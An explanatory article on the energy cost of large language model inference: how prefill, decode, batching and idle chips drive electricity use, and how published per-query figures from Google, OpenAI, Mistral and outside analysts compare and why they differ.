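# The energy cost of running large AI models, and whether computing less when a model is confident can reduce it

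## How a large model answers a query and where the electricity goes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on specialised chips in data centres, and every answer they produce uses electricity. The amount depends on what the hardware does between receiving a prompt and finishing the reply. So does whether a model could use less electricity by computing less when it is already confident of what comes next.

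A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers once, and they then stay fixed. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving, and a query is one request together with its answer. Most of the work happens on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) from Google. An accelerator keeps the weights in fast memory mounted beside its arithmetic circuits, and moving data between the two matters as much as the arithmetic.

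### From prompt to answer

Before the model runs, software splits the prompt into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The ratio differs in other languages. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text generated before the visible answer. Users do not see them in the reply, but the hardware has to generate each one like any other token, so a one-line answer can require a lot of computing.

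In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can run each layer of the model over all of them at once. Each layer also computes two lists of numbers per token, a "key" and a "value", which the model uses to take that token into account when it processes later ones. The serving software stores these lists in the key-value (KV) cache. Prefill ends with a probability for every possible next token, from which the software picks the first token of the answer.

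The next phase, decode, generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. At each step, the newest token passes through every layer of the model. The chip reads the weights and the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory, computes probabilities for the next token, and adds the newest token's key and value to the cache. A 500-token answer takes about 500 such passes. Without the cache, every step would have to process the entire text again. The computation in the model's main layers would then grow with the square of the number of tokens instead of in proportion to it, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

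The cache reduces arithmetic but takes up memory. The same chapter uses the example of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion parameters. The model's weights fill 26 gigabytes, and the cache needs about 0.8 megabytes per token, so a single conversation of 8,192 tokens fills 6.7 gigabytes. Newer designs shrink the cache several-fold by letting parts of the model share keys and values, but every conversation still needs its own cache.

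### Counting the arithmetic

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token costs about two operations per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) states the rule with a second term for the length of the text:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (tokens of context) × (width)

Here N is the number of parameters, and the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token inside the model. The second term is smaller than the first when the context is shorter than about twelve times the width. For a model with a width of 5,120, that limit is about 61,000 tokens, so the first term dominates in ordinary chat.

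For many current models, N must count only the *active* parameters, those used to process a given token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects only a few of them for each token. One such model, tested in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token.

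Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, a little under 400 words:

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations

*How much energy does ChatGPT use*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, works through this case for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so Epoch AI used a deliberately high guess of 100 billion active parameters. The calculation assumes an Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one chip would produce the answer in a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumes that chips in service reach only about 10% of their peak, which raises the time to one second.

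Hardware processes prompt tokens far faster than it generates answer tokens. Arithmetic alone cannot explain the difference, because by the two-operations rule both kinds of token require the same amount. Wang and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter model writing 128-token answers, and found that reading the prompt took longer than writing the answer only when the prompt exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

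### Waiting for memory

A chip has two jobs at each step: to fetch numbers from memory and to calculate with them. It can do both at once, so the slower job sets the pace. Work is compute-bound when the arithmetic is the slower of the two, and memory-bound when the fetching is. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts this into a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts:

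time per step = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

The first term is the time to read the weights, where p is the number of bytes per parameter and B is the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The second term is the time to do the arithmetic, where C is the chip's speed in operations per second and b is the number of requests the chip processes together.

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If it runs a model of 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and handles a single request, reading the weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore busy roughly a third of one per cent of the time and are otherwise idle until more data arrives.

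Prefill avoids this memory bottleneck because each weight, once fetched, serves every token of the prompt. On Google's TPU v5e, arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the limit at around 240 tokens, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, and most prompts that carry documents or earlier conversation are longer than that. Decode processes one new token per request at a time, so it gets no such reuse. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts decode at about two operations for each byte of weights read. Newer chips can perform far more operations than that in the time they take to read a byte. *PAT* (2025), a paper on faster decoding, gives figures of 139 for Nvidia's V100 and 312 for the much newer B200. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) expect the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to keep widening.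 They report that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at one kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

A method that skips arithmetic when the model is confident, but still reads the same weights during decode, does not speed up the slower job, which is reading those weights.

### Sharing one reading of the weights

The usual remedy is batching. The chip processes many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces one new token for each request. In Erdil's formula, the reading time does not depend on the batch size b, so extra requests add nothing to the time per step until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at b = p × C / (2 × B). For the H100 and 16-bit weights, that is about 295 requests. Beyond that size, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the chip time per token. Since answers vary in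 length, serving software uses continuous batching, which replaces each finished request with a new one without waiting for the rest of the batch.

Real systems often fall well short of the ideal batch size, in large part because of the KV cache. Requests share the model's weights, but each needs its own cache. The caches for four long conversations with Llama 2 13B are as large as the model itself, and the chip must read all of them at every step. How To Scale Your Model calculates the theoretical output of that model on eight TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. The total is about 200 tokens a second with one request at a time, about 660 with eight, and only about 790 with sixteen, which is roughly where the memory fills up. In mixture-of-experts models, different tokens in a batch also use different experts, so fewer tokens share each reading of the weights.

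Batching matters for electricity because a chip's power rises much less than its output as the batch grows. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, conclude that energy per token is not a property of the model alone: it depends on the hardware, the serving software and the mix of requests as well. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a batch into two parts:

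energy of the batch = fixed energy + (answer tokens per request) × (energy per decode step)

The fixed part is mostly prefill. Dividing the total energy by the number of requests gives the energy per query. Longer answers use less energy per token because the fixed part is spread over more tokens, even though the whole query uses more. The straight line is an approximation, since in very long answers each step uses more energy than the last because the cache it has to read keeps growing.

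### Power without work

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 10-watt light bulb uses a watt-hour in six minutes, and an H100 running at its rated 700 watts uses one in about five seconds.

An idle chip draws less power than that, but still a substantial amount. One cause is its memory, where circuitry must refresh every row at regular intervals to preserve the contents, even if the row holds no data. The other is the clock that paces the arithmetic circuits. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured idle power on four types of Nvidia chip. As soon as a program opened a session on an H100, the clock jumped from 345 to 1,980 megahertz and stayed there with no work in progress. The amount of data in memory made no meaningful difference to idle power. A chip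 holding a real 7-billion-parameter model drew the same power as one holding an equally large block of empty memory.

This state is common when chips are serving models. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. They call a chip "execution-idle" when it has a program loaded but is doing almost nothing. Chips on serving jobs were execution-idle for 61% of the time they had a program loaded. A university cluster is probably quieter than a commercial one, but when they replayed public logs of requests to commercial services, the typical gap between requests on one chip was still four to eight seconds. Unloading the model during these gaps is impractical because loading it again takes too long for a user waiting for an answer. Vadari's small model took about 30 seconds to load on the H100.

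Lei and colleagues suspect that chips keep their clocks high so they can respond quickly when work resumes. That would make sense for short pauses, but in their test the clock and power draw were still high after 2,048 seconds. It is unclear whether the faster response justifies the extra electricity. Their prototype, which lowered the clock during idle spells, made responses noticeably slower. Vadari, however, turned off the high idle clock with a setting in Nvidia's driver and measured no delay on the two chip types tested. This removed nearly all of the extra power draw.

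### Around the accelerator

Accelerators use only part of the electricity. The server's ordinary processors, called host processors, receive requests and hand work to the accelerators, and both they and their memory draw power. So does the network equipment that links the machines, and power supplies lose some electricity as heat. Operators also keep spare machines running for busy hours and breakdowns. Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, which the cooling system has to remove from the building. In modern AI data centres, liquid flows through metal plates set against the hardware, absorbs the heat and passes it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

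An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. The eight chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, or 55%. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the chips' share at less than half when the building's electricity use is included.

The standard measure of a building's overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of the data centre divided by the power of its computing equipment. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced it in 2007, and ISO (2026), the international standards body, now defines it in a standard. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and power distribution used no electricity. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an industry average of 1.52, which means 0.52 watt-hours of overhead for every watt-hour that reaches the computers. New sites routinely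 achieve 1.3 or lower. At 1.3, the eight chips in the Nvidia server would account for about 42% of the electricity the site draws for that server.

PUE counts the electricity of an idle server as computing, so a hall full of chips loaded with models but with no requests to answer can have an excellent PUE. Multiplying the energy of a busy accelerator by PUE therefore leaves out the energy used by host processors and idle machines. Published figures for energy per query differ partly because only some include these.

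## Energy per query as measured inside Google and OpenAI

A measurement boundary defines which electricity use counts towards a figure. The narrowest boundary in common use covers only the accelerators while they are working. Wider ones add host processors, idle machines and cooling, and an analyst could also include internet links, the user's phone or the model's training. The measured energy for the same query depends on the boundary, so two figures are comparable only if their boundaries match.

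Anyone with suitable hardware can measure the energy use of an openly available model, but only the company behind a chatbot knows how many machines it keeps in reserve, how full its batches are and how many prompts arrive each day. Google published figures based on such records in August 2025, and OpenAI did so in December 2026.

### How Google counted

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, studied the machines that ran Gemini Apps, Google's chatbot products, in May 2025. Their basic unit is an "AI computer", which is one host tray, with ordinary processors and memory, connected to one or more trays of accelerators. They identified the computers that ran every model the Gemini app relies on, including the supporting models that classify, score and route prompts. They took readings from those computers' power supplies,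 separately for host and accelerators, and logged how long each computer was available to a model and how much of that time it sat idle.

Three sums, each over all of a model's computers and all hours, then give its energy:

total energy = power × available time × PUE

overhead energy = power × available time × (PUE − 1)

idle energy = idle power × idle time

Subtracting overhead and idle energy from the total leaves the energy used by active computers. Elsworth and colleagues split this between the accelerators and the host in proportion to the power each drew, then divided every part of the total by the number of prompts the model answered over the same period. The period was at least a day, so prompts still in progress at its start or end made no real difference.

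This method divides all the electricity that a model's computers used equally among the prompts the model answered. It doesn't measure prompts individually, so a one-line question and a request to summarise a long report count the same if the same model answers both.

For the median text prompt, the total came to 0.24 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues also give the parts for the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt:

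| Part | All data centres (Wh) | Most efficient tenth (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead (cooling, power conversion) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The accelerators account for 58% of the 0.24 watt-hours, and idle machines for about 10%. The idle figure is a share of energy, so it can't be compared directly with the 61% of time that serving chips in Lei and colleagues' university cluster spent execution-idle. Google keeps idling down by moving models between machines in near-real time as demand changes. Overhead is also small, with an average PUE of 1.09 across Google's data centres, far below the industry average.

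If a method halved the accelerators' 0.14 watt-hours and changed nothing else except the cooling for those chips, the prompt would use a little under a third less electricity. The saving would be larger if answers also finished sooner, because the host processors would spend less time on each one and Google could keep fewer machines running.

Elsworth and colleagues compare their result of 0.24 watt-hours with the 0.10 they get using the method of a typical benchmark. Narrowing the measurement boundary to the accelerators lowers the figure to 0.14, and restricting the sample to the most efficient data centres lowers it further to 0.10. In the company blog post *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the 0.10 figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

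Google's own boundary also leaves out users' devices, the internet outside Google, data storage and training. It includes the links between accelerators within one AI computer but not the wider network inside the data centre, whose energy Elsworth and colleagues estimate to be negligible for a text prompt. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that they publish no upper limit for it. Leaving out this network probably matters little for short chats but could matter more for requests with many tokens or with images, which put extra load on the networks that connect the chips, as the news site The Decoder notes.

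### How Google's median works

Google's method assigns the same energy to every prompt sent to a given model, so it cannot rank individual prompts by energy and take the middle one. Elsworth and colleagues instead rank the models by average energy per prompt, then count prompts upwards from the model with the lowest average until they reach half of the day's prompts. The average for the model they have reached is that day's "median".

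Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 100 prompts, a small model answers 60 at an average of 0.2 watt-hours each, a larger one answers 30 at 0.5, and a reasoning model answers 10 at 5. The small model answers the median prompt, so the published figure would be 0.2 watt-hours. The 100 prompts use 77 watt-hours in total, a mean of 0.77. If the reasoning model's answers became twice as long and used 10 watt-hours each, the mean would rise to 1.27, but the published figure would still be 0.2.

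Long prompts sent to the middle model therefore raise its average, so the published "median" may be higher than what most of that model's prompts use. Long prompts sent to a heavier model have no effect on the figure. The figure can also jump without any change in the models. If the small model in the example answered only 45 of the 100 prompts, the median would become 0.5. The figure can drop in the same way, so a shift of prompts between models could have contributed to the 33-fold fall in a year that Google reports for its median.

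Elsworth and colleagues favour the median because energy per prompt is skewed. A few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they involve many tokens or because they go to a model with few users, which runs on poorly utilised machines. These outliers vary widely over time, so they would shift the mean. They consider the median more informative for a typical user.

The median is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but it doesn't give Gemini's total electricity use, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean. Given the skew that Elsworth and colleagues describe, multiplying by the median gives too low a total. Google publishes neither the mean nor the higher percentiles that would show how much too low it is. Mytton accepts the choice of a median but asks for the 90th and 99th percentiles and for energy per token,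 because readers can't see the worst cases without them.

The gap matters for adaptive computation, which can save far more work on a long chain of reasoning than on a two-line reply. But if a separate model handles the long answers, halving the energy of every one of them could leave Google's median unchanged.

Mytton also found no precise definition of a prompt in the paper. The amount of text grows with each turn of a conversation, so the tenth message may require much more processing than the first. The study covers only text in the Gemini app. It leaves out generated images and video, the AI answers in Google Search, and the Gemini models that other companies use through Google's cloud.

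### OpenAI's report

*Inference Water and Energy Use* (Chun, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the median query to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used 0.33 watt-hours in July 2026. OpenAI rents space in other companies' data centres, so its researchers needed records from the owners. Three cloud providers supplied records covering more than a quarter of OpenAI's inference capacity.

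The researchers sampled 0.1% of queries and traced each one to the servers that processed it. They combined hourly measurements of GPU energy with the providers' records to assign each query a share of the electricity. They counted electricity for accelerators, processors, memory, networking, cooling, electrical losses, and idle or unavailable capacity. This is somewhat broader than Google's measurement, which leaves out the data centre network. The sample includes image and audio requests as well as text.

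OpenAI assigns energy to each sampled query, so it can rank queries, whereas Google ranks models. A few very long requests to a popular model therefore no longer raise the figure for everyone else who uses it. The median still doesn't show how much energy the heaviest queries use, but Chun and colleagues also provide averages and 90th percentiles. Outsiders need an average to calculate total energy use from a per-query figure.

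The median combines ChatGPT and Codex, though a coding agent may run a model many times to finish one job, while a chatbot often answers in a single run. If chat questions far outnumber coding requests, which seems likely, the middle query is an ordinary chat question, and the median is almost no help in estimating the energy used for coding. The three providers' records also leave out most of OpenAI's capacity. The true median is higher than 0.33 if the missing sites have older chips or less efficient cooling, and may be lower if they are newer.

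OpenAI's figure of 0.33 watt-hours and Google's 0.24 do not establish that Gemini is the more efficient assistant. The measurements are fourteen months apart, they cover different kinds of request, and the two medians are different statistics. Differences in data-centre overhead alone could produce a gap of this size. Google's median prompt used about 0.22 watt-hours before overhead, and would have needed about 0.33 in total in a data centre with the industry-average PUE of 1.52. The companies' household comparisons also imply televisions with different power draws. Google equates its 0.24 watt-hours with just under nine seconds of television, which implies a draw of 100 watts, while OpenAI equates 0.33 with about fifteen seconds, which implies about 80 watts.

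### Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

OpenAI had given a figure once before, in June 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". He gave the figure in a bracketed remark, which Willison (2025) reproduces in full, and compared it to the energy an oven uses in about a second. Altman gave no method, and Elsworth and colleagues object that without a stated measurement boundary, nobody can tell which parts of the system the number includes. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a number from the company, since most media and academic estimates had been far higher, but he also found much missing.

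The new median of 0.33 watt-hours is weak evidence for Altman's figure of 0.34, even though the two are almost identical. "Average" usually means the mean, and a few very heavy queries pull the mean above the median. If Altman meant the mean and his number was right, the median query in June 2025 used less than 0.34 watt-hours, perhaps much less, and the typical query's energy use may have risen over the following year. It is unclear whether he meant the mean or used the word loosely.

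### Mistral's life-cycle study

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2, one of the French developer's models. The company commissioned the analysis together with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition. A life-cycle analysis covers a product from the manufacture of its parts through to its use, so this one includes making the servers. By this method, a 400-token answer from the company's assistant, Le Chat, causes emissions equivalent to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Mistral AI gives no figure in watt-hours.

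Readers can't calculate the energy per answer either, because Mistral AI doesn't publish the carbon intensity of its electricity or how much of the 1.14 grams comes from manufacturing. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 2024 average for the grids that supply Google's data centres, the answer would have used 3.3 watt-hours. Subtracting the emissions from manufacturing would lower that estimate, and assuming a cleaner grid would raise it. The company calls the study a first approximation, in part because no reliable inventory exists of what it takes to manufacture a GPU.

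Mistral AI found in the study that, for the same number of tokens, a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size.

### Objections and replies

Critics complained that Google had left out training. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* compares Google's numbers with Mistral's total for Large 2, 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 18 billion 400-token answers would emit as much at 1.14 grams each. PC Gamer attributes the whole total to training, but Mistral AI says it also covers 18 months of use, and without a breakdown we can't tell how much came from training.

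Elsworth and colleagues leave the energy of training to future work, and according to The Decoder, Google plans to analyse it in a later report. Chun and colleagues discuss how to spread the energy of pretraining, the main and longest stage of training, over individual queries. Each query's share shrinks as the model answers more queries, so it isn't final until the model is retired. Leaving out training matters little to the question of whether a model can save electricity by computing less when it answers, because the training electricity has already been used by the time a query arrives.

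Critics objected more strongly to the treatment of emissions. A company can count the emissions from its electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grid, while the market-based method credits the company with the clean electricity it has paid for, including through contracts and certificates. In 2024, Google's electricity averaged 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method. Elsworth and colleagues used 94, which gives 0.023 grams for the median prompt. A further 0.010 grams, mostly from making the hardware, brings the total to the published 0.03. With the location-based figure, the total would be about 0.09 grams, three times as much.

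Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who both study the environmental footprint of AI, disagree with this choice, PC Gamer reports. De Vries-Gao accuses Google of choosing its metrics selectively, according to ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*. Google called the Riverside research "flawed" and argued that general methods and assumptions are good enough for rough estimates but hinder precise benchmarking. Elsworth and colleagues justify the market-based factor on the grounds that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard rulebook for corporate emissions, allows it. Mytton considers it defensible for an average over a worldwide fleet, though he would like to see both numbers.

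Google could easily publish both, since its annual environmental report already contains the two factors. The critics are right that the choice makes a threefold difference, but the corrected figure is still only about a tenth of a gram per prompt. Masley makes a similar point about Google's water figure in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. He objects to a headline in The Verge that said experts called the figure misleading, because readers would think that a prompt uses enough water to be a problem.

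Emissions per query can depend heavily on how a company counts its clean energy. For sites in the United States, Chun and colleagues matched each OpenAI request to the regional grid in the hour it ran and calculated median emissions of 0.15 grams per query. This is about five times Google's figure, although the energy is less than one and a half times as much. Dividing OpenAI's median emissions by its median energy gives roughly 455 grams per kilowatt-hour, much closer to Google's location-based factor than to the 94 that Google used. The accounting method does not affect the watt-hours per query.

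A harder problem is that outsiders cannot check the data. Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that no independent party has verified Google's data and claims. They say they published the method to make the industry's calculations more consistent. Another company could apply it to its own machines, but nobody outside Google can repeat the calculation for Gemini without Google's power readings and prompt counts. OpenAI's estimate draws on its cloud providers' records as well as its own data, but those providers are its business partners. Of the three companies, only Mistral AI reports an outside review, by the environmental auditing firms Resilio and Hubblo, but its study is the one that gives no energy figure.

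Other developers have published less. Anthropic has disclosed no figure for energy per query, according to *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*, a review by the consultancy Brainpool AI that predates OpenAI's report. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, The Decoder reports, but this technical documentation is for regulators and need not be made public. Analysts have to infer the figures that developers don't publish. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, updated in September 2026, estimates each closed model's energy use from measurements of open models that perform similarly.

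## Why estimates from outside the companies differ so widely

Outsiders have to estimate a closed model's energy use from a few public facts. Most estimates multiply the power of a server by the time it spends on an answer, divide by the number of requests it handles at once, and add the data centre's overhead. Nvidia publishes the maximum power of its servers, and anyone can time an answer, but outsiders can't see how many requests share a server, and developers usually keep a closed model's size and hardware secret too. Analysts have filled these gaps with very different guesses, and their estimates for one chatbot query range from about 0.3 to 18 watt-hours.

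### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

In the early debate, the usual figure was about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, or ten times the energy of a Google search. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) based this figure on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT answered 195 million requests a day on 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. If every server drew its full 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, together they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours per request. De Vries presented this as a maximum, but people who repeated the number often left that out.

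A separate calculation gave a similar figure, 3 watt-hours, by multiplying Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours for a keyword search by ten. The factor of ten came from Alphabet's chairman, who had said that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. But he was talking about cost in general, not electricity, and Google's figure dated from 2009. De Vries also cited a measurement of BLOOM, an open research model with 176 billion parameters, which used 3.96 watt-hours per request. Epoch AI points out that BLOOM ran on a research cluster with little traffic and no batching.

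In early 2025, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for GPT-4o and arrived at 0.3 watt-hours. It compared its assumptions with those behind the older figure:

| Assumption | Behind the 2.9 Wh | Behind the 0.3 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Prompt length | 4,000 tokens | Short enough to ignore |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
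| Power per chip, with its share of the server | About 800 watts, the maximum | 1,050 watts, which is 70% of the maximum and includes data-centre overhead |

Epoch AI considers the shorter answer the most important change. 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, while answers in a large collection of real chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens. Together, the shorter answer and the smaller model reduce the arithmetic for writing the answer sevenfold. The assumed power per chip is higher, but the newer chip finishes the work sooner. An H100 running for one second at 1,050 watts uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours.

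That one second depends on chips reaching 10% of their peak speed, an assumption Epoch AI checked against market prices. If rented H100s ran at full speed, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model, would cost about 22 cents in chip time. Companies that host the model charged $3.50 on average, so their chips were reaching about 6% of peak speed if they made no profit, and more if they did. The 10% is plausible, but far from certain. Epoch AI says other reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours, and its own estimate rises to about 2.5 watt-hours for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

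Epoch AI's newer guide, by Ostrovsky, gives 0.6 watt-hours for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase from the earlier 0.3 does not mean that queries now use twice as much energy. Developers use many times more computing for experiments and abandoned models than for the final training run. Ostrovsky does not separate the development share from the energy of answering, so the 0.6 cannot be compared directly with the earlier figure or with those from Google and OpenAI.

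### A formula for busy servers

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, avoid guessing how much of its peak speed a chip reaches. They start instead from the number of tokens a server produces per second, which they take from benchmarks of open models. All eight researchers work for Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* has since published the study. In its basic form, their formula is:

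energy per query = PUE × server power × answer tokens / tokens per second

With power in kilowatts, the result is in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours. Take a server with eight H100s that draws 7.14 kilowatts, which is 70% of its maximum. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes up 0.15 seconds of its time. With a PUE of 1.2, the energy is:

1.2 × 7.14 × 300 / 2,000 / 3.6 = 0.36 watt-hours

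The 2,000 tokens a second are the server's total output for all its users. If the server were handling only one or two requests and produced 100 tokens a second, the same formula would give 7.1 watt-hours. The server would draw somewhat less power in that case, but not close to twenty times less. Batching therefore affects the result more than power or PUE, which can each vary by at most a factor of about two.

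Oviedo and colleagues ran the formula 10,000 times with randomly drawn values for answer length, power and PUE. The median answer was 300 tokens long. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy use was 0.31 watt-hours per query, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60.

The token rates come from tests of Nvidia's own serving software on fully loaded servers, so the figure of 0.31 watt-hours applies to a server that is never idle. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for quiet hours, spare machines and networking when they calculate the electricity use of a whole service. The same addition would raise the median query to about 0.41 watt-hours, which is a fairer comparison with Google's 0.24 and OpenAI's 0.33 because both companies count idle machines.

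Oviedo and colleagues also conclude that estimates based on conditions unlike those of a live service overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. They compared several published figures with their own simulation of the same or similar models. The International Energy Agency's estimate is about 20 times higher than theirs for Mixtral 8x22B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and nearly four times higher for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. These ratios are right only if the simulation is accurate. They also say that de Vries's estimate of 2.9 watt-hours left out batching. Epoch AI's explanation, that the estimate assumed answers that were too long, seems better, because de Vries started from an estimate of the servers behind a live service, not from a laboratory test.

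### Testing one request at a time

The same model can use very different amounts of energy depending on how it is served. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026, *Understanding Efficiency*) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on a single H100 GPU. When a standard software library handled requests one after another, each used 0.12 watt-hours on average. With a dedicated serving program, which uses continuous batching and combines many small operations on the chip, the average fell to 0.0096 watt-hours. When requests arrived at regular half-second intervals, it fell to 0.0011 watt-hours, about a hundredth of the original figure.

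Part of this difference may come from the number format. Delavande and colleagues describe the unbatched model as 16-bit in one passage and 32-bit in another. If it was 32-bit, lower precision contributed to the saving, though probably by no more than a factor of four, the largest reduction they found for prefill in separate tests. In those tests, precision made almost no difference to decode.

The lowest figure, 0.0011 watt-hours per request, is also hard to reconcile with the chip's idle power, which Delavande and colleagues put at about 120 watts. With one request every half-second, an idle H100 would use 60 joules, or 0.017 watt-hours, per request. That is fifteen times the reported figure, so the measurement probably left out most of the time between requests. The reduction from 0.12 to 0.0096 watt-hours, a factor of about twelve, is easier to trust. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine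 times larger, used only 0.024 watt-hours per request on four H100s with the serving program, a fifth of what the small model used without it.

This matters for AI Energy Score, a public comparison of open models led by Sasha Luccioni, one of the three researchers on the Hugging Face experiment. The project runs every model on H100s and counts only the GPUs' energy, so that all models face the same conditions, according to its website. Oviedo and colleagues report that it uses neither batching nor a serving program. Its result for Llama 3.1 70B is 1.72 watt-hours per query.

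ML.ENERGY, a benchmark from the University of Michigan, runs open models on serving software like that used by companies and keeps the chips busy by batching many requests together. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced a third version with newer models, reasoning tasks and Nvidia's B200 chips. In that version, Llama 3.1 70B used 0.04 watt-hours per query, about a fortieth of the AI Energy Score result. Both tests used H100s and 16-bit weights. Batching may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts differ, and the AI Energy Score figure is a mean while the ML.ENERGY figure is a median. Still, if someone estimates a chatbot's total energy use by multiplying a benchmark result by the number of queries it receives, the choice between these two results changes the total about fortyfold.

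A test without batching can still show which of two similar models needs more energy. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025, AI Energy Score found that reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average over 1,000 prompts than models without reasoning or with it switched off. Much of that difference would remain on a busy server, because the server still has to generate the extra tokens. Rankings are less reliable for models of different designs. Testing single requests can make a mixture-of-experts model look more efficient relative to an ordinary model than it would be in service, where a full batch uses many more of its experts.

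### Guessing at closed models

OpenAI does not release GPT-5, so outside benchmarks cannot run it on their own hardware. The simplest alternative is to measure an open model and assume that the closed one is similar. Reporters whose estimates Willison quotes used Meta's Llama models after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team declined to give useful numbers. They estimated that a response from Llama 3.1 405B used 6,706 joules, or 1.9 watt-hours. The third version of the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 watt-hours of GPU energy for the same model, about a ninth as much, so figures can differ widely even for a model that anyone can test.

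In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) at the University of Rhode Island's AI lab used a method that covers closed models directly. They collected public data on how fast 30 models respond. For each model, they added the wait for the first token to the time needed to write the rest, then multiplied the total by an assumed share of a server's power and by the PUE. For a large closed model, they assumed that eight requests share a server with eight H100 or H200 chips. This gave 0.42 watt-hours for a 300-token GPT-4o answer.

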